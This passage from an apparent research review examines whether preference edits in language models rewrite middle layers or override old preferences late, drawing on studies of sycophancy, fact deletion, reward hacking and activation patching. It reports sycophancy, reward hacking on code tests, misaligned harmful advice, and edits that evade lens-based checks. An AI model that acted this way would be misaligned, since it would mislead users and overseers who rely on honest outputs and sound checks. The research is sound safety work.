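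Probes can make the same process look like a reversal. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) exposed a model to a simulated jury of peers who gave wrong answers. Under the three strongest kinds of pressure, the model gave in at least about 98% of the time. The logit lens first showed a sustained effect at layers 14 to 17. The study trained probes to read the correct answer on ordinary prompts, then applied them to the prompts with pressure. At the last layer, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0.5% and 1.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

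A score that low means the probe consistently detected a different answer. The correct answer may have been replaced, but as with the "quirky" models, a last-layer probe could have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one. It would then score near zero whenever the model gave in, whether or not the correct answer had ever formed.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) offers some support for the opposite view. In three models of up to eight billion parameters, it patched one attention head at a time and found that many of the same heads matter for sycophancy and for lying. The heads' effects in the two settings correlated at 0.49 to 0.93. You would expect this overlap if the model registers that the user is wrong and agrees anyway. However, a model could register the error without ever favouring the correct letter at the answer position,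 and a list of shared heads doesn't show which answer the model favoured at each layer.

### Answers that change during written reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* includes about 3,000 questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and surveys of cultural values, and a similar number of factual and mathematical ones. This makes it closer to a study of preferences than the other sycophancy studies are. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a neutral prompt, then added to the prompt that a user or a professor preferred a different answer. Models switched to the preferred answer more often on the questions without a correct answer.

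The researchers used the tuned lens to track the margin between the model's own answer and the suggested one. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the model answered a neutral prompt immediately, the margin stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then moved sharply toward the model's own answer. With a suggestion in the prompt, the suggested answer scored higher at the final layer. The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were similar. So these questions also give little sign of an answer forming in the middle layers and being overturned later.

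The clearer reversals happened over the course of the written reasoning. The researchers cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, added the words that introduce the final answer, and decoded the margin there. When an answer was sycophantic without reasoning and unbiased with it, the margin began on the user's side and moved to the model's own answer. Other answers moved the opposite way. The start and end points were expected, because the researchers had sorted the cases by their answers with and without reasoning, but the results also showed that the change built up gradually in between.

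Reasoning made most models less sycophantic. When given a user's suggestion, Qwen2.5-7B changed 38% of its originally correct answers if it replied immediately and 8% if it reasoned first. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the figure from 8% to 17%. When reasoning corrected an answer, the text rarely mentioned the user's suggestion. An edited model's reasoning may therefore not reveal that the model started from the old preference. Decoding the margin at several points in the text would be a better check.

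### Deleted facts

The work on deleted facts is closer to a preference edit because it changes the weights. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) describes attempts to remove single facts from GPT-J, mainly with ROME, a method that alters one MLP weight matrix, by default in layer 6. The edits worked by the usual measure, since the model almost always stopped giving the old answer to the original question.

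Decoding the middle layers often showed the deleted answer among the likeliest tokens at some intermediate layer, though it had disappeared by the last one. When the edit trained the model to give a meaningless reply instead, tests based on the middle layers recovered the deleted answer within 20 guesses 38% of the time. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to the model's internals, recovered it 29% of the time.

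The recovery rate depended heavily on the aim of the edit. The table shows ROME's results on two sets of facts, using the more successful of two middle-layer tests.

| Aim of the edit | Middle layers, CounterFact | Middle layers, zsRE | Rewording, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 38% | 59% | 29% |
| Make the old answer unlikely | 25% | 44% | 23% |
| Give a specific false answer | 99.8% | 45% | 20% |
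| Also keep the old answer out of the top tokens at middle layers | 20% | 57% | 28% |
| Also flatten the decoded distribution at middle layers | 2.4% | 2.9% | 28% |

The last two rows are defences that Patil and colleagues designed. Flattening the middle-layer distributions almost eliminated recovery from those layers, but rewording the question still recovered the old answer 28% of the time. Training on reworded questions didn't help against new rewordings unless the edit was so aggressive that the model lost other knowledge. With MEMIT, a related method that spread the edit over layers 5 to 7, flattening still left middle-layer recovery at 39% on CounterFact. An edited model can therefore pass a logit-lens test and still give the old answer when the question is reworded. The same could be true of a preference, so anyone who finds a flat margin in the middle layers should also test other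 wordings.

Training the model to give a specific false answer is the closest match to a preference edit, which usually replaces one choice with another. That kind of edit left the old answer recoverable almost every time on CounterFact, but only 45% of the time on zsRE. The CounterFact figure may exaggerate what survived. If the edit replaces one country with another, the middle layers might make many countries more likely, and the correct one could be among 20 guesses even if the model no longer favoured it. Decoding the margin between the old and new answers would be a stricter test.

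ROME changed only layer 6, so the layers near the output, where the old answer disappeared, kept their original weights and produced a different result because their input had changed. A late reversal in the decoded answer therefore doesn't require any change to the late layers' weights. This complicates the idea that an old preference could return if later training damaged the part of the network that reverses it. In a case like this, the edit added no late component that could be damaged, and the vulnerable part would be the change in layer 6.

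### From prompts to edits

In the prompt experiments, the information that changes the answer is in the context, and attention has to carry it to the answer position. This may explain why the wrong labels took effect so late in GPT-J, since the network first had to process the examples. An edited model doesn't need to get this information from the context, because fine-tuning can store the new preference in the weights of any layer, including the early ones that process the word "kayak".

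A prompt also leaves intact the computation that produced the old answer, whereas fine-tuning can alter or erase it. GPT-J's overturned answers therefore show that a transformer can reverse an answer in its later layers, but they are weak evidence of how often fine-tuning causes this.

Late override in an edited model may also involve different parts of the network. False induction heads copy labels from the prompt, but a question about a kayak and a horse contains no examples to copy. If an edited model reverses its old preference in late layers, the MLPs could do this without attention, using weights that the edit changed. If removing the late attention heads had no effect, that would therefore be weak evidence against late override.

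The prompt results, like those on the "quirky" models, apply best to edits that depend on a cue, since attention has to bring the cue to the answer position, as it does with a user's opinion. The results on deleted facts show that a change in the weights can leave an old answer visible in the middle layers, but each of those edits changed one fact by modifying one to three layers. An edit like the citizen assembly's uses thousands of questions, which gives training more opportunity to change how the model evaluates options in general.

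The sycophancy results suggest that an edit could also work like a permanent opinion in the prompt. The new preference would enter before the old one forms, so no layer would favour the kayak, and the lens would show something like a mid-layer rewrite. But the model might still be able to compute the old preference, just as a sycophantic model answers correctly once the opinion is removed. So not finding the old preference in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model has lost it.

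To test whether the edit works like a built-in instruction, one could prompt the original model to choose as the citizen assembly would, and decode its margins alongside the edited model's. If the prompted and edited models diverge from the unprompted original at about the same layer, the edit may work that way. If the edited model diverges much earlier, the prompt experiments are probably a poor guide to it.

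## What training different layers does to the old preference

Researchers who make their own edit can choose which layers to train. Suppose they take a 32-layer model that prefers the kayak, freeze its first 24 layers, and train the last eight until the model chooses the horse. Each layer's output depends only on its weights and its input, so for the same prompt the two models compute identical vectors through layer 24 at every token position. If a preference for the kayak can be decoded from the original's middle layers, it can also be decoded from the edited model's.

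This is a late override by construction. It also meets the stricter definition, which requires the late layers to produce the new preference on their own. The last eight layers do this, since they start from the original model's layer-24 state.

Such a model is useful for testing a decoding method, because any difference the method shows below the cut must come from the method itself. The table gives the expected results at layer 20 if training did not change the unembedding.

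| Decoder applied at layer 20 | Result for the late-trained model |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Same margin as in the original |
| Tuned lens, J-lens or probe fitted to the original | Same reading as in the original |
| Tuned lens or J-lens fitted to the late-trained model | May differ, and the lens causes any difference |
| Patchscope that runs the late-trained model's later layers | May differ, and those layers cause any difference |

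In an ordinary edited model, the vectors and the decoder may both have changed, so researchers can't separate the two effects. They can in the late-trained model, because its vectors at layer 20 are the same as the original's. If a tuned lens fitted to the original gives +2 at that layer and one fitted to the late-trained model gives −1, the whole gap of 3 is an error caused by the change of decoder.

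The guarantee holds only while both models have the same input text, so it ends at the first token where their written reasoning differs. The frozen layers must also include those where the preference forms. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, Gilg and colleagues found that copying the end-of-turn vector changed the choice mainly at layers 28 to 34. If only the first 20 layers were frozen, training could still change that choice.

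In a model trained only in its late layers, the old preference survives because the layers that compute it stayed frozen. Such a model is therefore no evidence about where unrestricted training would put the change in preference.

### Three ways of training the same model

Deng trained a model of this kind, though not on preferences between outcomes. The study's 278 prompt pairs consist of 200 "value flips", 48 explicit negations and 30 pairs about permission. Despite their name, the value flips have objectively correct answers. In the middle layers, the decoded answer often leans toward the wrong option before later layers correct it. Deng calls the largest such lean the wrong-dip.

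Tests of the output would miss the dip. Deng compared base models with their chat-trained versions, and all of them were at least 97% accurate. Yet chat training increased the dip by 0.14 to 0.18 in Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters or more, and reduced it by 0.03 in Llama-3-8B.

Deng then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA in three ways, using the same 398 training items. The first run trained every layer to give the correct answer. The second trained only the last quarter of the layers. The third trained every layer but added a penalty whenever the logit lens showed a margin toward the wrong answer in layers between 30% and 85% of the way through the model. The table gives results on 142 test items that combined new verbs with new sentence frames.

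| Training | Accuracy | Wrong-dip | Commit layer (% of depth) | Accuracy after compressing the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 0.487 | 47.9 | 73.2% |
| All layers | 100% | 0.652 | 46.1 | 90.1% |
| Last quarter only | 97.9% | 0.504 | 47.7 | 87.3% |
| All layers, with the penalty | 100% | 0.143 | 22.5 | 97.9% |

Ordinary training on every layer made the answers perfect but also made the dip larger. So training that rewards only the output can leave the opposite answer in the middle layers, or strengthen it, when those layers can change.

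Deng concludes from the last-quarter run that training the top of a network can't repair its middle layers. This is true by construction, since the first three quarters of the layers are identical to the untrained model's. The run is more useful as a check on the measure, which should hardly change here. The measure rose by only 0.017.

That small rise has two possible sources. The measure covers layers up to 90% of the way through the model, including some trained ones. It also scores margins relative to the model's own final answer, so when training changes an answer, the same middle-layer margin counts in the opposite direction. The rise in accuracy corresponds to about two of the 142 items. Comparing the margins directly below the cut would have been a cleaner test because the difference there should be exactly zero.

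The last-quarter run can't show whether late layers alone could learn a reversed preference, because the untrained model already answered about 137 of the 142 items correctly and so had little to learn.

The model trained with the penalty could serve as the opposite reference case because its training was designed to produce a mid-layer rewrite. However, training against a lens might only cause the model to store the wrong answer where the lens can't detect it. Deng checked for this with a patchscope. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dip was 0.129 without training, 0.360 after ordinary training and 0.043 with the penalty, so the penalty seems to have changed more than the lens reading. In Llama-3-8B, the patchscope showed almost no dip in any of the three versions.

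The patchscope check left out the last-quarter model, which would have been the most informative. Its middle-layer vectors are the same as the untrained model's, so any change in its dip would have shown how much a patchscope reading depends on the later layers that process the vector. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the increase from 0.129 to 0.360 comes from the trained model's later layers rather than its middle layers.

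### Damaging the late layers

If late layers suppress an old preference, damaging them might restore it. Deng tested a similar idea on wrong answers in the middle layers, without editing any preference. When Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but the changed answers were concentrated among pairs with a large dip in the middle layers.

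| Model and task | Answers that flipped, third with the largest dips | Answers that flipped, third with the smallest dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairs about who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

Dropping late layers had the same selective effect in both models, as did replacing the late MLPs' weights with low-rank approximations in the Qwen models. With quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits, the size of the dip did not predict which answers changed, and a small margin at the output was a better predictor. By analogy, pruning the late layers of an edited model might selectively restore old preferences, whereas quantization would mostly disturb choices that were already close.

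However, the late layers could produce this selective effect without reversing a preference. They might instead be converting a correct answer into coordinates that the unembedding can decode. Removing them would then produce wrong answers on the same items, and the logit lens would show a dip on those items too. This may be what happens in Llama. When Deng dropped its late layers, the answers that flipped had an average dip of 1.94, compared with 0.62 for the rest. These dips were probably measured with the logit lens, since the patchscope showed almost no dip in Llama.

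The link between dips and damage to the middle layers is also less consistent than Deng suggests. Deng describes the dip at the end of training as a monotonic predictor of accuracy after middle-layer compression. But among Deng's five training recipes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the one with a dip of 0.66 kept 88.7% accuracy and the one with a dip of 0.56 kept 85.0%. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, the model with only its last quarter trained kept 96.3%, and the model trained with the penalty kept 92.5%.

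### A forced inversion

Deng's forced inversion, the closest thing in the study to a preference edit, trains a model to prefer the opposite answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B both learned this to 100% accuracy within 150 LoRA steps. In Qwen, the inverted model still had a dip of 1.13, and its commit layer moved from 52% to 64% of the way through the network. Deng interprets this as a late patch over an intact old preference. In Llama, the commit layer moved from 44% to 41%, which Deng interprets as a mid-layer rewrite.

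If this is right, the same edit can override the old preference in the later layers of one model and rewrite it in another, and nobody could tell which had happened from the weights alone. In both models, the later half of the layers accounted for about half of the total LoRA update, so the size of the changes did not distinguish the two cases.

The first problem is that it is unclear which measure produced the inversion numbers. Deng says that all comparisons between model families use the patchscope measure, but does not name a measure in the passage on the inversion, and the numbers there look like logit-lens readings. The 44% for untrained Llama matches a lens result reported elsewhere in the paper (0.437), and Qwen's dip of 1.13 is about three times the largest patchscope dip that Deng reports for Qwen2.5-7B in the main training experiments. The lens is especially unreliable for Llama,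 whose dip it greatly overstates.

A tuned lens might not settle this. If it were trained on the inverted model's answers to such questions, it could learn to reproduce a late override and so hide it.

The commit layer is also hard to compare before and after an inversion, because it is the last layer that disagrees with the output, and the inversion reverses the output. In this invented example, positive margins favour the correct answer, which is the original model's output.

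| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Commit layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +3 | 4 |
| Inverted by late override | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Inverted by rewriting the middle | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | None |

The early lean toward the wrong answer counts as disagreement in the original model and as agreement in both inverted ones, even though the early layers haven't changed. A clean rewrite should therefore move the commit layer much closer to the input or remove it. Llama's commit layer moved by three percentage points, or about one layer out of 32.

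Qwen's commit layer moves about three layers later, in the direction that late override predicts. But 64% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B is around layer 18 of 28, so on average the last sign of the old answer disappears about ten layers before the output. The average may also combine answers that changed very late with others that changed early. Subtracting the original model's margins from the inverted model's at each layer would avoid the problem with the changing reference and give a divergence layer for each question.

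Deng's paper is a single-author preprint. Only its compression tests on Qwen2.5-7B used several random seeds, so the inversion could come out differently on a second run.

The choice of questions may also make the old answer more likely to survive. A model trained to get negation wrong must still process negation correctly to handle other text, but computing the old preference for the kayak is less useful to a model trained to prefer the horse. The inversion is useful evidence that late override can occur when training is allowed to change every layer, but weak evidence about which model families are prone to it.

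### Where ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights

The layers whose weights change most may not be the ones that matter most. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 originals on general instructions, code, mathematics and standard language tasks. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with accuracy gains about 60% of the way through the network.

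The researchers also estimated how many dimensions the models' representations of the training text occupied. Fine-tuning barely changed this number in the lower half of the network, but from about the same 60% point onward the number rose sharply and stayed high. Because the two measures agree, the middle layers are a reasonable place to look for the effects of training. This agreement doesn't prove that changes there caused the gains, since datasets that teach a model more might also move its middle layers further.

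*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a much later change when it compared the vectors of original and fine-tuned models. In OLMo2-32B, a similarity score that equals 1 for matching representations stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average vector moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the end. The paper suggests that the late layers' weights change most because the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output.

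This profile resembles late override, but it would also fit a mid-layer rewrite of a preference. Changing the margin between two options requires movement in only one direction, which might barely affect a similarity score over whole vectors. Vectors near the output can also change a lot because fine-tuning changed the format or style of the replies. Researchers studying a preference therefore have to decode it, since neither weight changes nor overall similarity measures the margin.

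Both studies used general benchmarks, and neither looked for an old answer in the middle layers.

### Edits confined to part of the network

Training only some layers shows what those layers can achieve, which a profile of weight changes can't show. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* divided the OLMo2 models into five segments by depth and trained only selected segments with LoRA, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On a school mathematics benchmark, training only the second segment from the input gave the 7-billion-parameter model 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last segment gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

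The researchers found a similar pattern with a finer division of the model on ToxiGen, a hate speech detection dataset that comes closer to testing values. When they trained one tenth of OLMo2-13B at a time, accuracy was 45.0% for the first tenth, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* also found that training only the top layers brought limited gains. For the bottom of the network, it describes copying the first layer, inserting the copy before the original, and training only the copy to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. On a chat benchmark adjusted for reply length, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 3.1% to 20.5%, compared with 20.2% when every layer was trained with the same method.

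Every original layer in that model kept its weights, but each received a different input. Frozen weights therefore preserve an old preference only when nothing before them has changed. If someone trained the inserted layer to make the model choose the horse, the original middle layers might compute a preference for the horse, and the logit lens would show a mid-layer rewrite even though training had not changed those layers' weights.

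A weight edit aimed at honesty also had most of its effect in the first half of the network. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how a model processes orders to lie and orders to tell the truth. Without any training, they then rescaled 4% of the entries in each weight matrix, chosen mainly because their inputs were much more active under the orders to lie. On a test in which the prompt ordered Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, the edit raised the share of honest answers from 31.0% to 87.7%.

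To locate the effect, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied the edit to only some of the layers. In Llama, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 28 to 32 layers, editing the first 13 to 16 was enough for 95% of the gain from editing every layer. When they started from the output, they needed to edit the last 19 to 31 layers to reach 95%, which in some models is nearly the whole network. In Llama, editing layer 13 alone produced 46% of the gain. In Phi-4-mini, editing the first 26 layers produced 123%, so the changes to the last few layers reduced the gain.

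In Falcon3-3B, OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the rescaled weights were spread through the network or lay mostly in later layers, but the effect still came from the first half. The researchers suggest that, while reading the prompt, the model decides whether to follow an order. An edit before that point would change what the later layers receive, whereas a later edit would have to undo a decision already made.

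The best depth may depend on what the edit is for. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues cite CreativityNeuro, a related weight edit that makes a model's output more varied. Its effect comes mostly from later layers, and the researchers attribute the difference to the task, because variety depends on which of many acceptable continuations the model picks. A preference between a kayak and a horse is a decision about content, so the best depth for editing it might be closer to that of the honesty edit, while the best depth for editing a habit of answering "A" might be closer to CreativityNeuro's.

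These results leave open whether training only the late layers could reverse a preference. Removing the early part of a finished edit leaves late changes that were trained together with it. Training only the late layers can produce a solution that doesn't rely on early changes, and for a choice between two letters that solution could be simple. Learning to solve mathematics problems probably depends more on the earlier layers.

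### Late-only training on values

No published study appears to have trained only the late layers of a language model on value preferences. The nearest work on values, *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), adjusts neurons connected to the basic human values in Schwartz's theory, a standard classification in psychology. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it adjusts neurons only in layers 11 to 26, leaving the later layers unchanged. Probes detected little information about values in the early layers, and interventions in the final layers often made the text less fluent. This is a practical problem when an edited model writes free-form replies, but it matters less when the answer is one letter.

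*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable material for the missing experiment. It uses survey questions about political and social opinions on which two groups' majority answers differ, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two groups' answers, then trained it again on new mixtures. They varied the training method and the mixture but did not decode any layers.

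A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed the first preference from the models' answers. But DPO, which trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one, left the models close to their first preference when it used the same mixture.

Earlier training also affected how easily answers could be flipped in models with the same final leaning. Liu and colleagues tried to flip the answers of models that favoured the Republican position after two rounds of training. Their Override intervention flipped 2% of answers in models that had favoured that position since the first round, and 10% in models that had been neutral after the first round. The other four interventions also flipped more answers in the second group. This could mean that the second group retained some effect of its neutral stage. A simpler possible explanation is that the first group, which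 had received more training toward the Republican answers, preferred them by larger margins.

Researchers could use these data to make a late-trained model with known preferences. They could train every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to give one party's answers, then train two copies of that model to give the other party's, changing only the last eight layers of the first copy and every layer of the second. Below those eight layers, the first copy's margins would show exactly what an intact old preference looks like on these questions.

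If the second copy's margins followed the same course through the middle layers, that would support late override. If they had already turned toward the new party's answers by then, that would support a mid-layer rewrite. If the first copy failed to learn the new answers at all, late layers alone would probably not be enough for this kind of edit, at least with the amount of training used.

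## Swapping layers and activations between the two models

Decoding an edited model's margins shows the layer at which the new choice becomes readable, but a different layer may have caused the change. In the ROME edits to GPT-J, the old answer often disappeared only near the output, although the edit changed weights only in layer 6. Training the last few layers to reverse the answer could produce the same series of margins.

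Cross-patching can distinguish these two cases. Researchers cut both models at the same layer, run a prompt through the early layers of one, and pass the resulting vectors to the late layers of the other. If the edited model's late layers still output the horse when given the original model's vectors, that choice doesn't require any change to the earlier layers. With an edit like ROME's and a cut above layer 6, the two models' late layers are identical, so exchanging them changes nothing.

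### Four combinations of early and late layers

A single cut gives four combinations of early and late layers. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou runs all four and compares them. Let Y be the new option's logit minus the old option's, so that a positive Y favours the horse (the margins in earlier tables had the opposite sign). Write O for the original model and E for the edited one, with the source of the early layers first. Y(O, E) is then the result of running the edited model's late layers on the original's state. Zhou's measures are:

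late effect on the original's state = Y(O, E) − Y(O, O)

late effect on the edited model's state = Y(E, E) − Y(E, O)

C = late effect on the edited model's state − late effect on the original's state

The table works through three invented edits, each of which moves Y from −3 to +3.

| | Late override | Mid-layer rewrite | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's early layers, original's late layers | −3 | −3 | −3 |
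| Original's early layers, edited model's late layers | +2.8 | −2.8 | −2 |
| Edited model's early layers, original's late layers | −2.9 | +2.7 | −2 |
| Edited model's early layers, edited model's late layers | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Late effect on the original's state | 5.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Late effect on the edited model's state | 5.9 | 0.3 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |

Under late override, the edited late layers produce the new choice almost on their own. Under mid-layer rewrite, the edited early layers produce it almost on their own, and the original's late layers pass their result on. Under mutual dependence, both hybrids still choose the kayak. This could happen if the edited early layers write a signal that has no effect on the original's late layers but that the edited late layers require to produce the new choice.

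C is 0.1 for both late override and mid-layer rewrite, so it cannot separate them. It measures only how much of the change requires both halves at once. The late effect on the original's state does separate them, at 5.8 compared with 0.2. In fact, the total change of 6 always divides into three parts:

total change = late layers alone + early layers alone + C

This is 5.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 for late override, 0.2 + 5.7 + 0.1 for mid-layer rewrite, and 1 + 1 + 4 for mutual dependence.

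A large late effect does not prove that the edited model overrides an old preference. If the original forms its preference for the kayak only after the cut, the edited late layers have replaced that computation rather than reversed a preference already present at the cut. Decoding the original's margin at the cut would check this. Together, the two methods could test Deng's claim that a forced inversion produced a late patch in Qwen2.5-7B and a rewrite in Llama-3-8B.

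These four combinations can't identify a changed readout. To identify one, researchers have to exchange the vectors at only some token positions.

### Late layers with and without their own early layers

Zhou ran the four combinations on models fine-tuned for mathematics, chat and other purposes, but not on a preference edit. For each prompt, the original and the fine-tuned model generate text until their top tokens first differ, and those two tokens serve as the old and new options. Zhou then reruns the whole text through each hybrid, swapping the vectors at every position. All four combinations use the fine-tuned model's final normalization and unembedding, so a change in the unembedding can't be mistaken for a change in the layers.

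OpenMath2, the mathematics version of Llama-3.1-8B, comes closest to matching the late-override column. On mathematics prompts, its layers from 19 onward (of 32) raised Y by 3.43 logits on the original's state and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's own. C was −0.15, not significantly different from zero. These late layers evidently learned something that works without the fine-tuned early layers. But they may not have reversed an answer, because the original might not have settled on one by layer 19.

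Instruction tuning gave a different result. Zhou compared five original models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, using prompts that covered conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits on the original's state and 2.44 on the tuned model's, which gives a C of 1.68. Less than a third of the late layers' effect on the logits therefore remained without the tuned early layers. The late layers made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases on the original's state and in 51% on the tuned model's. These numbers do not include the effect of the tuned early layers alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the change is a rewrite.

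C also varied widely among seven models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an open chat model. Tulu's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and these checkpoints are the closest the study comes to examining preference training. C was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.73 after DPO. Zhou does not attribute the rise to DPO. Each checkpoint also first disagrees with the original at different tokens, so their C values are not exactly comparable.

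More training does not always raise C. When Zhou trained the same model further on code or biomedical text, the model got better at predicting such text, but C on the shared prompts stayed within 0.02 of zero.

One objection to all these results is that a hybrid gives its late layers inputs that neither model's training prepared them for. The tuned late layers might do badly on the original's state only because the two models store the same information in different coordinates. To test this, Zhou fitted the best rotation from one model's coordinates to the other's on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. C rose only from 1.609 to 1.615, which rules out a single rotation of the whole space as the explanation, but not a more complicated mismatch. Passing a model's own vectors back into it reproduced its output exactly, so the exchange itself introduces no error. Decoding with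 the original's unembedding changed the average C only from 1.68 to 1.70.

Another objection is that the researcher chooses the cut, so the result could depend on that choice. Zhou tried cuts from 40% of the way through the network to the last layer. The dependence appeared at every cut in all five model families, with C always positive, but C fell from about 1.8 at the halfway point to 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 at the last layer. Some decline is expected, because a later cut leaves fewer late layers to show any dependence.

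### The same answers from different cues

The fine-tuned models in these comparisons differ in data, method and length of training. Any of these differences could affect C, so Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how their prompts specified the output format. Both models in a pair learned to give the same answers in four formats (plain text, JSON, XML and spelled backwards). One model's prompts asked for the format in ordinary English, while the other's used a made-up code such as "DAX", which the model had to learn. The problems, target answers, number of updates and LoRA settings were identical.

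Both versions produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, but C was higher with the made-up codes by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive for all three random seeds in each model. Models can therefore learn the same answers while dividing the computation differently between early and late layers, and nobody could see this from the answers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. It ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 logits across the Qwen seeds. In Llama, C was below −3.8 for every model trained with ordinary instructions and negative for two of the three trained with codes. Zhou also changed the comparison token after a first analysis, which had scored the two versions against different alternatives in all but 2 of 468 cases. Without a comparison token, the difference was still positive (2.15 in Qwen and 4.13 in Llama), but the lower end of Qwen's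 confidence interval was only 0.06.

Zhou tentatively suggests that an ordinary instruction already puts the original model into a state that suits the requested format, whereas earlier layers first have to learn what a new code means. If something similar holds for preferences, an edit that always replaces the kayak with the horse might need only late changes, because the original already represents both options. An edit that makes this replacement only when an arbitrary customer code appears would also need early layers that recognise the code. A model edited this way might still compute the old preference in its middle layers, but it would not meet the stricter definition of late override.

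### Preference training in a small Llama model

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's vectors into the original, one layer at a time, and measured the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This difference rose most with copies in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, and little with copies near either end. Copying random noise or the original's own vectors had almost no effect, while mixing the two models' vectors in different proportions had a graded effect.

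If the tuning had changed only the late layers, the two models' vectors at layer 8 would be the same and copying them would have no effect. The result therefore counts against a purely late change. It is weaker evidence for Chaudhury's conclusion that the preference is located in the middle layers.

Part of the problem is that putting the original's vectors into the tuned model changed little, which Chaudhury takes as a sign that alignment information flows one way. If each copy covered every token position, a copy at layer 8 creates a hybrid with the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other. If the tuned early layers produce the preference when followed by the original's late layers, and the tuned late layers also produce it from the original's state, either half of the tuned model is sufficient. C would then be negative, and this would be as much evidence that the tuned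 late layers can produce the preference themselves as evidence of a change in the middle.

The small effect near the output suggests that the tuned model may not favour the preferred responses much more than the original does, since copying every vector at the last layer should make the original model answer almost exactly as the tuned one does. The large rise in the middle (about 160 in log-probability at layer 9) would then come from a hybrid that behaves like neither model. Comparing the hybrid's margin with those of the two complete models would settle this.

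Chaudhury's other evidence for layer 8 is a regression that predicts the gain on each pair from the distance between the two models' vectors at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain. The study compares only two models, and it describes the training inconsistently, as DPO in a figure caption and as supervised fine-tuning in the methods.

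### Reward hacking and the choice of positions

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes only the tests in the prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to do this, then replaced its vectors with the original model's, one layer at a time, as it processed the prompt. This reduced the hacking in layers 11 to 19 but not in layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35. At layer 16, replacing the vectors at only the few formatting tokens that introduce the assistant's reply cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

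Like Chaudhury's result, this counts against a change confined to late layers. It is more direct evidence because the intervention partly removed a disposition that training had instilled.

Despite this result, the late layers may still have affected the answer. Zhao and colleagues replaced vectors at a few positions in the prompt, and every layer kept its fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. The early layers may also have changed. Replacing their vectors with the original model's will not remove the effect of fine-tuning if the fine-tuned layers above can recreate it from those vectors. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that exchanging activations between models locates where information becomes effective, not which weights produce it.

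The choice of positions also affects the result. Zhao and colleagues trained other models to mention goblins, each under a different system prompt (the standing instruction before the user's message). When the habit appeared only under the prompt used in training, replacing vectors at the system prompt reduced it, while replacing those at the reply's formatting tokens did little. When the habit had spread to other prompts, the pattern was reversed. Testing only one set of positions could therefore have made the middle layers seem irrelevant.

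In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped activations by token position, without choosing a layer. As a model generates text, its attention reads vectors stored for every earlier token, called the KV cache. They gave the original model the cache of a LoRA fine-tuned version, and vice versa, for twelve trained behaviours in three models of up to eight billion parameters.

Habits such as replying in German mostly transferred with the cache, and sycophancy and harmful advice did so to a substantial degree. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache. Skills such as converting sentences into a formal notation mostly did not transfer. If preferences behave like these dispositions, much of an edit's effect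 may already be present before the model starts its answer.

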